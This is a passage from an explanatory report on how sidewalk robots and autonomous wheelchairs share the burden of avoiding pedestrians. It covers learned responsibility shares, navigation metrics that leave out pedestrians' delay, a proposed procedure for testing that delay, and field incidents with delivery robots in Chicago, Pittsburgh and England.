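Planners can still expect some cooperation, since a frozen robot delays people too. A designer can keep the prediction that people will make room and add a penalty to the robot's objective for the time and effort it takes them. The robot would then go through the gap if it would otherwise block the hallway, but not just to save itself a second.

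### Learning the split from what people do

ORCA has each party do half the avoiding. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to learn the split from recordings of people instead. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as a party's willingness to depart from the movement it would prefer. For two parties, their software finds the pair of movements that minimizes

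γ₁ × (party 1's departure)² + γ₂ × (party 2's departure)²

while keeping the two a safe distance apart. (The full formula has two small extra terms.) The shares γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. A high γ makes departing expensive, so the party with the higher number does less. If the robot's γ is 0.8 and the person's is 0.2, and they need 0.5 meters per second of sideways movement between them, the robot supplies 0.1 and the person 0.4. Cosner and colleagues use the same symbol the other way around, with a higher γ meaning more responsibility, so an auditor has to check which convention a team follows.

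To learn the shares, the software starts with a guess for γ, predicts how both parties will move, and adjusts γ to reduce the error against the recording. Remy and colleagues tried this on recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When one car started behind but was moving faster, it usually overtook and the slower car gave way, and the software learned to assign the faster car a smaller share. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, drivers behaved in contradictory ways, and the software failed to learn from them and assigned both cars an equal, seemingly fair share in every situation.

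*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) dealt with contradictory behavior by estimating a range of possible shares of responsibility for each party. The study used five minutes of drone footage of cars at one intersection. In an example with three cars, the software assigned the least responsibility to the car that had arrived first and eventually assigned the most to the last to arrive, which matches how people usually take turns.

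The recordings don't show anyone's true share, so the team could only test the movements that the shares implied. Over 1 second, the version they examined most closely was off by an average of 0.21 meters, compared with 0.41 meters for assuming that every car does what it prefers. Software that predicted the movements directly, without shares, was off by only 0.14 meters, so the argument for learning shares is that they are easier to interpret.

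The shares also depend on what the designer thinks each party wants. In the 2026 experiment, the team assumed that every driver wanted to go 10 meters per second. If a designer assumed one preferred speed for everyone on a sidewalk, slow walkers would seem to be holding back for other people's benefit. Measuring delay against an average walking speed causes the same kind of error.

All three teams tested their methods on cars, though Cosner and colleagues suggest trying theirs in crowds, and the 2026 team wants to include pedestrians. For sidewalks, the harder question is whether people owe the share they accept. There are good reasons to consider what people accept. A driver is generally responsible for not hitting the car in front, and this convention works because everyone expects it. A robot that ignored local conventions would be hard to predict, and its designer's idea of fairness might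 be no better than the habits it replaced.

But people give way for many reasons that a recording of their movements doesn't capture. Someone may step aside out of courtesy, or because a fall would put them in the hospital. Cosner and colleagues point out a similar limit in their data, which can't show whether a driver acted "because it wanted to" or "because it had to". Software trained on the streets of Los Angeles in 1925, where pedestrians didn't trust cars to stop for a raised hand, would have learned that pedestrians accept nearly all the responsibility.

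Retraining could make this worse. If a robot plans on people doing 60% of the avoiding, it will leave them that much, and most of them will do it. A model retrained on recordings of those encounters would then learn the same share or a higher one. Learned shares therefore seem useful for predicting what people will do, but a poor basis for deciding how much avoiding the robot should leave to them.

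### Measuring who did the avoiding

Three researchers at Honda's European research institute developed the measures in *Responsibility and Engagement* to work out who did the avoiding after an encounter is over. They start with the closest distance that two parties would reach if both kept their current speed and direction:

closest distance = |r × v| / |v|

Here r is the position of one party relative to the other, v is their relative velocity, and × is the cross product. Suppose a person is 10 meters ahead of the robot and 0.3 meters to one side, and they are approaching each other along parallel lines at a relative speed of 2 meters per second. The cross product is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and dividing by the relative speed gives a closest distance of 0.3 meters.

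The software turns this distance into a conflict score:

conflict = (1 − closest distance / combined radius) × time factor

The conflict score is zero if the two are going to miss each other. The team gives each party a radius of 0.5 meters, so the first part of the score is 0.7 in this example. The time factor rises steadily from 0 at 12 seconds before the closest approach to 1 when it happens. With 5 seconds to go, the time factor is 0.58, so the conflict score is 0.7 × 0.58, or 0.41.

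At each moment, the software compares the actual score with what it would have been if one party hadn't just changed speed or direction. Responsibility is the share of the total conflict that a party's changes removed, and Engagement is the share that its changes added. If neither party removes the conflict, the software assigns what is left to "time", which may mean that they collided.

The team simulated encounters between a robot and a person called Alice. When both reacted, they ran on the same social force software.

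| Encounter | Robot's Responsibility | Alice's Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, robot oblivious | 0% | 100% |
| Head-on, both react | 50% | 50% |
| Crossing at a right angle, both react | 44% | 56% |
| Robot overtaking Alice, both react | 64% | 35% |

In the crossing, the robot and Alice had the same rule but didn't adjust equally. The robot moved up to 83 centimeters to the side, while Alice moved only 43 centimeters but also slowed to 0.75 meters per second.

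The team then sent three kinds of robot, 50 times each, across a 10-by-10-meter space with 20 simulated people. When the robot ignored everyone, the median human Responsibility in an encounter was about 99%. A robot that could sense only 1 meter ahead had a median Responsibility of about 3%, compared with 64% for the people it met. A robot using the same social force software as the people reached about 33%, and its results resembled theirs.

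The 33% robot also had a median Engagement of about 23%, because avoiding one person sometimes brought it closer to another. The oblivious robot's Engagement was zero because it never changed course. An operator could therefore make a robot that ignores people look considerate by publishing only its Engagement.

The Honda team warns that neither number shows whether anyone behaved acceptably. A Responsibility of 0% is acceptable for Alice when the robot comes up behind her, because she can't be expected to see it, but unacceptable for a robot that makes her jump out of the way. The team plans to compare the scores with recordings of human encounters, and suggests asking people what level of Responsibility they expect from a robot. Asking people matters more, because the recordings would again show only what people accept.

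The formula also rests on a judgement that everyone is entitled to carry on as they are, so a robot that enters a narrow sidewalk at rush hour adds nothing to the conflict until it changes speed or direction. Late reactions count for more than early ones, as the team acknowledges, so a nervous person who steps aside early gets less credit than someone who dodges at the last moment, and a person who crosses the street 15 seconds ahead gets none.

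### When the robot's time is a person's time

The case for making a robot yield is strongest when it is carrying a meal and much weaker when it is guiding a blind person or carrying a passenger.

Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, studied a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a busy museum. Six people, five blind and one with low vision, used it in three weekly sessions. When people blocked the way, the user could speak to them or press a button that made the robot say "Excuse me, please move." Three participants used the robot's voice for most requests from the start. One of them used it every time because she found it hard to call out to strangers. Another participant used it for 20% of requests in the first week and 100% in the second and third. A man who said he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people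 used it for none of his requests in the first week, 57% in the second, when the museum was noisy, and 13% in the third.

The request usually worked on visitors who had their backs turned, though some didn't understand the language. Participants didn't use it constantly. In the busiest session, one woman received 42 alerts about ordinary visitors or other natural obstacles, and she got stuck or asked for room 15 times. Otherwise, she mostly waited for the robot to find a way through.

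Kamikubo and colleagues, working with 13 blind participants in a museum, found a stronger preference for taking charge themselves. Participants often asked the robot what was around them, then decided for themselves how to deal with the crowd. Both studies support letting the user choose. An objective that always made the robot wait, or always made it ask, would take that choice away.

Hata and colleagues suggest letting users compare a detour with the effort of asking people to move. Suppose the detour takes 40 seconds, and making room delays two visitors by 3 seconds each. If everyone's time counts equally, asking is clearly better, because it takes 6 seconds in total instead of 40. If the robot is carrying only a parcel, and the designer counts its time at a tenth of a person's, the detour counts as 4 seconds and the robot should take it. The same request can therefore be reasonable in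 one case and rude in the other. But neither team reports asking the visitors how they felt about moving.

Autonomous wheelchairs raise the same issue. Zhang, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *SAATT Nav*, designed one that uses a language model to guess whether each pedestrian will yield, rush or carry on. The software simulates 3 seconds of travel under each set of guesses and scores the outcome:

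10 × progress + 20 × safety − 50 × collision steps − 100 if the chair enters a conversation

Progress and safety each have a maximum of 1, and after weighting they add at most 30 points together. The 100-point penalty for rolling between people who are talking therefore works almost like a hard limit, even though it is written as a weight. It is also twice the penalty for touching someone for a tenth of a second, which seems hard to defend.

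A more serious problem is that the software acts on whichever set of guesses about people has the highest total score, which is the set that works out best for the chair. That isn't a sound way to predict what people will do, although the chair does slow down near anyone it predicts will yield or rush.

The team compared their chair with three other designs in 30 simulated layouts of each of two scenes, a pair of people talking and a pedestrian crossing the chair's path. In both scenes, their chair had the fewest collisions and kept the greatest distance, but it also took the longest. The rider bore that delay, and the experiment included no real riders who could say whether the extra time was worth it.

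A rule that robots always yield would be worse for this rider. On a sidewalk where someone arrives every 2 seconds, a disabled person would wait an average of 32 seconds each time the chair needed a gap, while people on foot walked through. When the chair is carrying someone, the rider's time should count like any other pedestrian's, and the rider should be able to override the chair when it waits.

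### Whether people exploit machines that always stop

Andrew Miller's argument about robotaxis in Changing Lanes applies to any machine that always yields. He argues that law, custom and risk have kept order on city streets. Most pedestrians now wait for the signal because they might be hit if they don't. A vehicle that always stops removes that risk, so Miller expects pedestrians to cross wherever they like, cyclists to merge without checking, and delivery drivers to double-park in front of robotaxis. Buses and ambulances would then get stuck in the same traffic.

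Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian 5 seconds, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the driver won't stop. Waiting is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to avoid being hit by a car, which is nearly everybody. If the driver is certain to stop, nobody has a selfish reason to wait.

The argument lacks a measurement of how often this happens. Miller opens with an imagined man strolling in front of a robotaxi in Phoenix and gives no figures for the time that passengers lose. The bolder participants in Che and colleagues' experiment did learn to cut in front of a robot that slowed down, but in those trials the robot was supposed to let them through. Che and colleagues also assumed that people wouldn't deliberately thwart their planner, so the experiment can't show what happens when people do.

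Lloyd Alter replied that any response would end in new restrictions on pedestrians. One reader of Miller's essay agreed with Miller about the danger but, like Alter, expected pedestrians to lose out. The reader imagined students taking over main roads on a Friday night, and expected cities to respond with more policing, fences and footbridges, which would make walking worse. Like Miller, the reader thought the answer had to be cultural, but asked how anyone could create or manage the culture needed.

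On the sidewalk, the argument is weak for delivery robots. A pedestrian who walks in front of one is using the sidewalk for its ordinary purpose, and usually the only harm is that a parcel arrives later. The argument is much stronger for an autonomous wheelchair, whose rider could spend the day waiting for people who have learned that the chair always stops. The chair could track how long its rider had waited in total, much as Asano and colleagues' robots tracked their "patience", and ask for room once the total passed a limit.

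Making robots a little less reliable at stopping would restore some of the old deterrent, but it would mainly deter the wrong people. A teenager who steps in front of a delivery robot risks a bruise, while the older walker risks a broken hip, so the older walker would wait and the teenager probably wouldn't.

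## Testing whom a robot delays

Designers need to test a robot to find out who loses time when it meets people, whichever rule for giving way they choose. Most published tests don't measure this. Chhetri and colleagues reviewed 85 papers dating from January 2020 to July 2025. Of these, 66 reported non-social metrics, such as success rate and travel time. Forty-six reported at least one social metric, a measure of the robot's effect on people, and 38 reported none, which leaves one paper unaccounted for.

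Sixteen teams surveyed people on site, but ten of them asked only about their own algorithm, so those answers can't show whether another robot would have bothered people less. Of the 69 papers that used any metric, 36 gave no reason for their choice, and another 14 explained that the metrics were widely used or had appeared in earlier work. Reusing metrics helps keep pedestrians' time out of the results, because a team that copies an older paper's metrics also leaves out whatever that paper didn't measure.

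The table sorts common metrics by whose cost they record. All but the last appear in the review.

| Metric | What it records | Whose cost it is |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, timeouts | Whether the robot arrives | The operator's and the customer's |
| Travel time, path length | How long or how far the robot travels | The operator's and the customer's |
| Collisions with people, time to collision | Contact, or how soon it would happen | The pedestrian's (risk) and the operator's |
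| Smallest distance to a person, time spent too close | Clearance | The pedestrian's (unease) |
| Passing in front of someone | How often the robot cuts across a person's path | The pedestrian's (unease, perhaps some delay) |
| Deviation from the direct line | How far people turn away from their goals | The pedestrian's (detour) |
| Aggregated time | Everyone's travel time, added up | The robot's and the pedestrians' together |

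The four most common social metrics in the review were the smallest distance to a person, the share of the trip spent at an acceptable distance, a penalty for entering personal space, and the estimated risk of a collision. A robot that stops in a narrow hall while people wait at the far end can score well on all four.

Chhetri and colleagues also found 26 papers claiming that their algorithms outperformed others. Twenty-two of them used at most two metrics or compared against at most two rival algorithms. With so few measurements, a robot can easily rank first while doing badly on something that wasn't measured.

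### Success weighted by path length

For robots that travel through empty buildings, researchers largely agree on a metric called success weighted by path length. For each trip, it is

S × L / max(P, L)

where S is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, L is the length of the shortest possible path, and P is the length of the path the robot took. The tester then averages the scores over all trips. A robot that arrives by the shortest path scores 1. This makes sense in an empty building, where extra distance is simply wasted.

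On a sidewalk, a robot may travel extra distance out of courtesy. Suppose the direct path is 20 meters long, and the robot turns into a driveway to let a wheelchair user by, which lengthens its path to 24 meters. It scores 20/24, or 0.83. If it drives straight on and the wheelchair user backs up to the driveway instead, the robot scores 1. A robot that makes this detour on every second trip and always arrives averages 0.917. A robot that never makes way and fails to arrive on 8 of 100 trips averages 0.92, so it ranks slightly higher.

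Waiting doesn't lower the robot's score on this metric because it doesn't lengthen the path. A version weighted by time does penalize waiting. In the earlier example of the narrow sidewalk, the robot would score 1 for passing in 10 seconds and 10/16, or 0.63, for waiting. Like level of service, which grades a junction by vehicle delay, both versions measure only how freely the vehicle gets through.

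In the 2021 iGibson Challenge, which Francis and colleagues describe, more than a dozen teams sent simulated robots through houses with people in them. The organizers scored each robot on success weighted by time and on whether it kept a comfortable distance from everyone. A team could improve its score by making its robot faster or by keeping it farther from people, but not by saving people time.

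Francis and colleagues still recommend reporting success weighted by path length, so that researchers notice if a more sociable robot has become worse at reaching its destination. That is a good reason to report it, but a tester who leaves out pedestrians' delay will make considerate robots look inefficient.

### Recorded pedestrians can't lose time

Some researchers test robots among recordings of real people, which lets them put every robot in the same crowd. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses 33 scenes of up to a minute each, built from recordings of pedestrians, with an average of 44 people per scene. A simulated robot has to cross while the people repeat their recorded movements. If it gets in someone's way, the simulator counts a collision and the person keeps walking. The delay the robot adds is therefore always zero, as it is with simulated people who can't see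 the robot.

Biswas and colleagues defend the method by arguing that people recorded without a robot were walking where they wanted to go. A robot that comes close to their paths would probably have made them change course, so its distance from people and the time left before a collision indicate how disruptive it would have been. They think this works for dense flows of people, and for a hospital laundry robot that should keep out of the way of nurses and wheelchair users. They accept that it works badly in a supermarket aisle, where two people who meet normally both move over. They add that simulating pedestrians who react would need its own assumptions, for example about walking speed and acceptable distance.

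Testing against recordings of pedestrians does expose a robot that barges through people. A robot that ignored pedestrians succeeded in only 9 of the 33 scenes, while one steered by the social force model succeeded in 32. SA-CADRL, a later version of CADRL, had the shortest average trip, at 15.1 seconds, but collided with people 40 times. The recordings can't be used to rank two careful robots by how long they delay people, because a robot that would have made someone pause for half a second and one that would have trapped them for a minute can each register as a single collision.

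### Tests that record the human side

Researchers often measure how much a crowd slows the robot. In *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022) drove a robot that carries a standing passenger through two street markets in Lausanne and compared its travel time with and without the crowd. For pedestrians, they recorded density, distance and collisions, but not travel time. The passenger's time matters, but we can't tell from these results how much the robot slowed the crowd.

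Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021), in *Crowd against the machine*, were surprised that most earlier evaluations had not measured the crowd's efficiency. They simulated a corridor 50 meters long and 10 meters wide, with between 50 and 350 people in it, and calculated

average speed of people within 1 meter of the robot / average speed of the whole crowd

If people near the robot walk at 0.9 meters per second and the crowd averages 1.2, the ratio is 0.75. Measuring this ratio doesn't require a second run without the robot. But if the robot blocks the corridor and everyone slows down, both speeds fall and the ratio may hardly change. People queuing 3 meters behind the robot count only as part of the crowd.

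One of their results shows why a collision count should be paired with a measure of how the robot affects people. In the sparsest crowds, all three robots got the top score for avoiding collisions. One of them had driven straight toward its goal and ignored everybody, but it hit no one because the simulated people moved out of its way.

Okunevich, Hilaire and colleagues (2022), in *Software-hardware Integration and Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation*, proposed a direct measure, the human extra time ratio:

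time a person needs without the robot / time the person needs with it

Despite its name, the ratio falls as the extra time grows. Someone who takes 30 seconds alone and 40 seconds with the robot has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio does not show how long the delay was. It is 0.83 both for a 10-second trip that takes 12 seconds and for a 100-second trip that takes 120.

Seven members of the team's laboratory carried boxes across a small room while a robot moved back and forth at up to 0.3 meters per second. Afterwards they rated how acceptable its behavior had been. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the time ratio (−0.049). People also lost less time with each successive robot program, but the experiment couldn't show whether this was because the later programs were better or because people had learned how the robot moved. The team advises against using the ratio as the main measure of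 how socially acceptable a robot is.

That advice is sound for predicting ratings, but delay is still worth measuring because someone can lose ten seconds without minding, and ratings may not reflect that loss. The experiment is more useful as a warning to vary the order in which people meet different robots.

Day and Karamouzas (2023), in *A Study in Zucker*, centered their experiment on a no-robot baseline. Six graduate students walked between marked points in a lobby area 6 meters square, sometimes with a robot 42 centimeters tall that moved at up to 0.5 meters per second. The robot ran one of three programs. With the first, it drove in a straight line at constant speed without reacting to anyone. With the other two, a version of CADRL and a planner called NH-TTC, it anticipated collisions and steered to avoid them. The researchers also recorded a run without the robot for each arrangement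 of the participants.

They analyzed four scenes, which differed mainly in the angle at which the robot and the people met. The average travel times give these added delays:

| Scene | Straight-line robot | CADRL | NH-TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 1.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Adjacent | 0.9 s | 0.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Opposite | 0.9 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Intersection | 1.3 s | 1.6 s | 2.1 s |

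People took about 10 seconds to make the trip without the robot, so the largest of these delays lengthened it by more than a fifth. In the Intersection scene, they also strayed about twice as far from the direct line as they did without the robot.

Day and Karamouzas expected the two anticipating robots to hinder people less than the straight-line robot did, but they found no significant difference between the three programs on any measure. Their explanation is that people soon realized the straight-line robot wasn't going to react and made small adjustments early, whereas they couldn't tell what a robot that was also trying to avoid them would do.

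With six participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the programs were equally good. The robot was also small and slow, and the participants were 23 to 30 years old with no known difficulty walking. A wheelchair user may not be able to make the small early adjustment that saved the students time. But the experiment shows that a delay of a second or two can be measured with real people, and that a robot designed to avoid people doesn't necessarily save them time.

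Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, introduced the aggregated time in the first table and used it to compare four trained robots among five simulated pedestrians. The robot with the highest success rate, 95.25%, also spent the least time too close to people. But its aggregated time was 151.9 seconds, compared with 138.4 for a robot that succeeded in 94.30% of runs and came too close more often. The team thinks the first robot was overcautious. The total includes the robot's own time, so it doesn't isolate the pedestrians' share of the difference.

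### What the guidelines recommend

In the final version of their guidelines, published in 2025, Francis and colleagues argue that no metric is best for every purpose, because a passerby mainly cares about discomfort while someone waiting for a package mainly cares about getting it. They advise researchers to report a broad set of standard metrics and the thresholds behind them, to screen out bad robots in simulation before people meet them, and then to survey people with questionnaires already tested for reliability. They also recommend publishing distributions, such as histograms, since an average can hide outliers, and suggest about 30 runs as a rule of thumb for tests with a real robot.

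Publishing distributions would help most with delay, because a few people may bear most of it. But the recommended metrics don't include a comparison to a run without the robot. Their aggregated time also covers only "cooperative" agents, whom the tester has to choose. If the tester classes somebody who got stuck behind the robot as uncooperative, that person's time isn't counted in the total.

### A procedure for measuring delay

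A tester can fill these gaps with six steps:

1. Run every scene twice, once with the robot and once without it, and keep each person's starting point, destination and preferred speed the same. In a simulator, repeat each pair from many starting arrangements, so that one lucky gap in the crowd doesn't decide the result.
2. Keep a separate record for each person, with travel time, distance walked, time spent standing still and smallest clearance. Note who uses a wheelchair or another aid. A measure such as Responsibility, which estimates who did the avoiding, can go in the same record.
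3. Calculate the mean added delay, the worst-decile delay and the total delay per robot trip. Report them next to the robot's success rate and travel time.
4. Repeat the test with different populations, including people in a hurry, slow walkers, wheelchair users and people who haven't noticed the robot, and at several widths, starting with the narrowest sidewalk the robot will use. In the simulations by Tan and colleagues, changing the population reversed about a quarter of the rankings by delay.
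5. Publish every term and weight in the objective, along with the discount, the discomfort distance, the robot's preferred speed and the version of the software.
6. Repeat the comparison with real people who have never met the robot, in a place where they can make the same trip with and without it, and survey them afterwards.

The simulated runs come first because they are inexpensive and can't hurt anyone. They can't replace the last step, since simulated pedestrians usually follow rules based on how people avoid one another. Day and Karamouzas found that their participants avoided imminent collisions with the small robot less strongly than pedestrians in earlier recordings avoided each other.

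### A sample result

Suppose a tester puts each of three delivery robots through 100 matched pairs of runs on a 3-meter-wide sidewalk, with ten pedestrians in every run. All the numbers are invented.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Robot's average time | 20 s | 24 s | 27 s |
| Average smallest clearance | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 0.9 m |
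| Mean added delay | 2.4 s | 0.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Worst-decile delay | 15 s | 4 s | 5 s |
| Total delay per trip | 24 s | 9 s | 12 s |

Robot A clearly scores best on the robot's own metrics, but it also delays people most. Compared with B, it saves 4 seconds a trip but adds 15 seconds of delay for pedestrians. Of the 1,000 people who met A, the 100 who were delayed most lost 15 seconds each, or 1,500 of the 2,400 seconds lost in total. Robot C keeps the greatest clearance, so it would score best on the most common social metrics, but it delays people more than B does because it often stops where they want to walk.

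The table also indicates how an operator values other people's time. If pedestrians' delay is given a weight of λ, the total is 20 + 24λ for A and 24 + 9λ for B. A's total is lower only if λ is below 4/15, or about 0.27. An operator that chooses A on time alone therefore values a second of a pedestrian's time at less than 0.27 seconds of the robot's. B's lower success rate might justify choosing A if failed deliveries are expensive, but then the operator should say how expensive they are.

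### How an operator could game the test

An operator could make the robot's delay look smaller by choosing a favorable baseline. If a parked robot delays each person by 2 seconds and a moving one by 3, leaving a parked robot in the "no-robot" run cuts the measured delay from 3 seconds to 1. The operator could also choose scenes so empty that the robot rarely meets anyone, or so crowded that people are barely moving anyway. The best protection is to have someone else choose the scenes before the operator sees any results.

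Leaving out unfinished trips is harder to spot, because researchers often have good reasons to do it. Biswas and colleagues calculated most of their metrics from the 29 scenes that all four robots completed, so that they compared the robots on the same scenes. Wang and colleagues took most of their results from successful runs. When the metric is delay, this practice can exclude the people who were delayed most. If 49 people lose 1 second each and the robot traps one more person for the last 60 seconds of the run, the mean delay is 1 second without the trapped person and 2.2 seconds with them. The tester should record that person's delay as at least 60 seconds and report how many people didn't finish.

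An operator can also lower the averages by counting people who never came near the robot. If robot A's tester added 30 unaffected people to each run, the mean delay would fall from 2.4 seconds to 0.6. The worst-decile delay would fall too, because the worst tenth would grow from 100 people to 400. The total delay per trip would stay at 24 seconds, which is the main reason to report it. Some people's gains can hide other people's losses in both the mean and the total, so the tester should report gains and losses separately.

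Once the populations and widths are public, engineers can train the robot on them. Wang and colleagues did something similar for a legitimate reason, to see whether more varied training would help. They retrained CADRL on the four types of scene in their main test, and its success rate rose from 86.1% to 93.5%. That result can't show how the robot would do in a fifth type of scene. A tester should hold back some populations and layouts until the software is final, and change them each year.

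Published weights can be accurate and still mislead. The operator might publish the objective used in training but leave out a separate program that overrides the robot's movements on the street, or might change the weights in an update a month later. Comparing the published weights with the measured delays helps to catch such problems. If the operator of robot A publishes a λ of 1, the measured delays don't fit that weight, because it gives A a cost of 44 and B a cost of only 33. The training may have failed, or the objective may have left out some of the delay, but in either case the operator should explain the mismatch. The robot should be tested again after a large software update.

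The easiest way to skew a test with real people, even by accident, is to recruit people who already know the robot. Francis and colleagues relay reports of robots that did well around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned to keep out of the way. Participants should therefore be new to the robot. The tester should also vary the order of the robots and spread the no-robot runs through the session, so that the effects of participants' practice aren't mistaken for good robot design.

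Thirty runs with one participant each may be enough to estimate the mean delay, but the worst-decile delay would depend on only three people. If none of the thirty uses a wheelchair, the test can't measure how long the robot delays wheelchair users.

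## Judging robots on real sidewalks

Nobody recruits the participants on a public sidewalk, so a robot meets children, dogs, people in a hurry and people who have never seen a robot before. Field studies can record things a laboratory test would miss, such as strangers freeing a stuck robot. But researchers who film a street have no recording of the same scene without the robot, so they mostly describe who moved for whom rather than measure how many seconds anyone lost.

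### How people make room

Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied how pedestrians deal with Starship delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. On three days between August 2022 and March 2023, two of them filmed about six hours of video, sometimes ordering food themselves so they could follow a robot for its whole journey. They used ethnomethodology, the close study of how people keep everyday life orderly, for instance by walking through a crowd without bumping into each other.

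| Encounter | What the robot did | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| One person walking behind it | Weaved, then braked so hard that its rear wheels lifted | Stopped short, stepped left, then overtook on the right |
| Three people meeting it on a wide sidewalk | Drove toward them, then braked | Curved around it together |
| Two people meeting it beside a post on a narrow sidewalk | Paused, then carried on | Went single file and squeezed along the curb |
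| One person pushing a stroller toward it | Steered around some trash and into the stroller's path | Moved against the shop fronts, then stopped until it had gone |

The person with the stroller puffed out their cheeks in exasperation. People on these streets normally let a stroller go first where space is tight, and a lone walker normally goes around a group. The robot reversed both customs. A reward for stopping near people, like the one Vaglio and colleagues used, could still have given the robot credit in some of these encounters, even though the people did most of the steering.

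Braking can also mislead people. At a shopping center entrance, a pedestrian stopped to let the robot pass, but the robot then braked for somebody else. The pedestrian took this as an invitation to go first and set off, but the robot started moving again and drove toward the same spot.

Reeves and colleagues conclude that these encounters look more like people accommodating robots than collaborating with them. They chose clips in which the interaction was clearest, so we can't infer from them what share of encounters go this way. They also couldn't tell how often people had met the robots before, and they acknowledge that neither of the two people who filmed is disabled.

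Most of the people observed took no obvious notice of the robots. Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of the delivery company Deliveroo, similarly says in Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) that robots "blend in" once they are on the streets. The clips suggest that they blend in partly because pedestrians keep adjusting to them.

### San José and Pittsburgh

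In fall 2021, graduate students watched small robots made by Kiwibot for nine hours in downtown San José, California, and three hours in a nearby shopping mall. Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, reports that the robots often stopped and started, seemingly at random, and that people stepped around them or changed direction. Robots moved around people far less often. The mall, which was more crowded, accounted for almost 40% of the recorded observations, about twice as many per hour as downtown.

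The robots hit nobody, although people were involved in 43% of the recorded close calls and incidents. In nine hours of observation, robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders rescued them every time. One robot got caught in wires at a construction site, and workers went out of their way to free it. If a rescued robot then completes its delivery, the operator can count the trip as a success, and the bystander's time and effort don't appear in the figures.

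The students also surveyed 82 people. More than 90% reacted positively to delivery robots, and more than 80% felt safe or very safe around them. That is good evidence that people liked the robots, but it doesn't show whether the robots delayed them. The robots were also a novelty, and people's most common reaction was to take pictures.

In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed a Kiwibot pilot in Pittsburgh between June and December 2021. They saw robots distract and obstruct people, including children, and saw people help robots that couldn't move. They also heard concerns about accessibility. The city had chosen neighborhoods with wide sidewalks in their business districts, no more than three robots ran at once, and none went out in heavy rain or snow. A larger commercial fleet would probably cause more trouble.

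Residents placed only nine orders during the pilot. Kiwibot added 1,400 simulated deliveries, with no cargo, to create more encounters with pedestrians. If each of the 1,409 trips delayed people by a total of 9 seconds, like robot B in the earlier sample test, pedestrians lost about 3.5 hours altogether, or 23 minutes for each real delivery. A city may reasonably accept that delay to learn something before a larger rollout, but pedestrians had no way of knowing that the robots they made way for were usually empty.

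### Measuring near misses

Field researchers can measure a near miss without waiting for a collision. One way is to use post-encroachment time, the gap between one party leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other reaching it:

post-encroachment time = time the second party arrives − time the first party leaves

If a robot leaves a spot at 12 seconds and a cyclist reaches it at 12.8, the gap is 0.8 seconds. A smaller gap means they came closer to colliding.

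Gehrke and colleagues used this measure on the campus of Northern Arizona University. Weinberg and colleagues report that Gehrke's team recorded several moderate to severe interactions and found that many could have had a high probability of collision. Pedestrians and cyclists changed their paths to avoid the robots. The problems were slightly worse for cyclists, and in a survey of students, cyclists were less comfortable sharing paths with the robots.

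Post-encroachment time measures risk, and it can improve when delay gets worse. If the same cyclist brakes, waits and reaches the spot at 17 seconds, the gap grows to 5 seconds and the encounter looks safe, but the cyclist has lost about 4 seconds. Gehrke and colleagues also recorded evasive maneuvers, such as swerving and stopping, which would include this cyclist's stop. A city that collects near-miss data should ask for both post-encroachment times and evasive maneuvers.

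### Blocked sidewalks in Chicago

Chicago has about 100 delivery robots, all run by two Los Angeles companies, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics. On August 31, 2026, a woman out for a run filmed several Coco robots blocking a sidewalk in Lincoln Park, on the North Side. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* describes residents' frustration with robots causing sidewalk traffic jams.

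ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports that Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots change their routes at once as they left their station. The company apologized and said it had cleared the robots within minutes and had since fixed the routing and added safeguards. Testing one robot at a time would not have revealed this fault, since each robot was in the way mainly because of the others.

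Robots also gather during normal operation. An employee of a Lincoln Park restaurant told ABC7 Chicago that several robots sometimes wait outside for orders and take up much of the sidewalk (*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*). A navigation objective that covers only the time after a robot sets off would leave out this obstruction.

There have also been injuries and damage. Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes a resident, Anthony Jonas, who stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on the flag meant to make it visible, and needed stitches. Serve and Coco replied that they track safety reports and review all the evidence, including video, and that their robots slow down near pedestrians and can't exceed 5 miles per hour. That limit is about 2.2 meters per second, well above normal walking speed.

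In March 2026, two robots smashed into glass bus shelters within three days. The companies gave different explanations in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Serve said three sensors had failed at once, and it changed its software so that robots slow down near shelters. Coco said that poor light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had decided to steer the robot through the shelter. Coco responded with more training and clearer instructions. An auditor who examined only the Coco robot's objective would have missed the operator's part in the crash.

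The best-known conflict between a delivery robot and a wheelchair user dates from 2019, when Emily Ackerman, a graduate student at the University of Pittsburgh, reported that a robot had stopped on the curb ramp she needed while she was still crossing the street. The university paused the robot trial.

In the recent disputes in Chicago and Philadelphia, wheelchair users appear mostly as people robots might block. Such conflicts may be rare, or nobody may be recording them in a way that would show up.

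### Why incident reports don't give a rate

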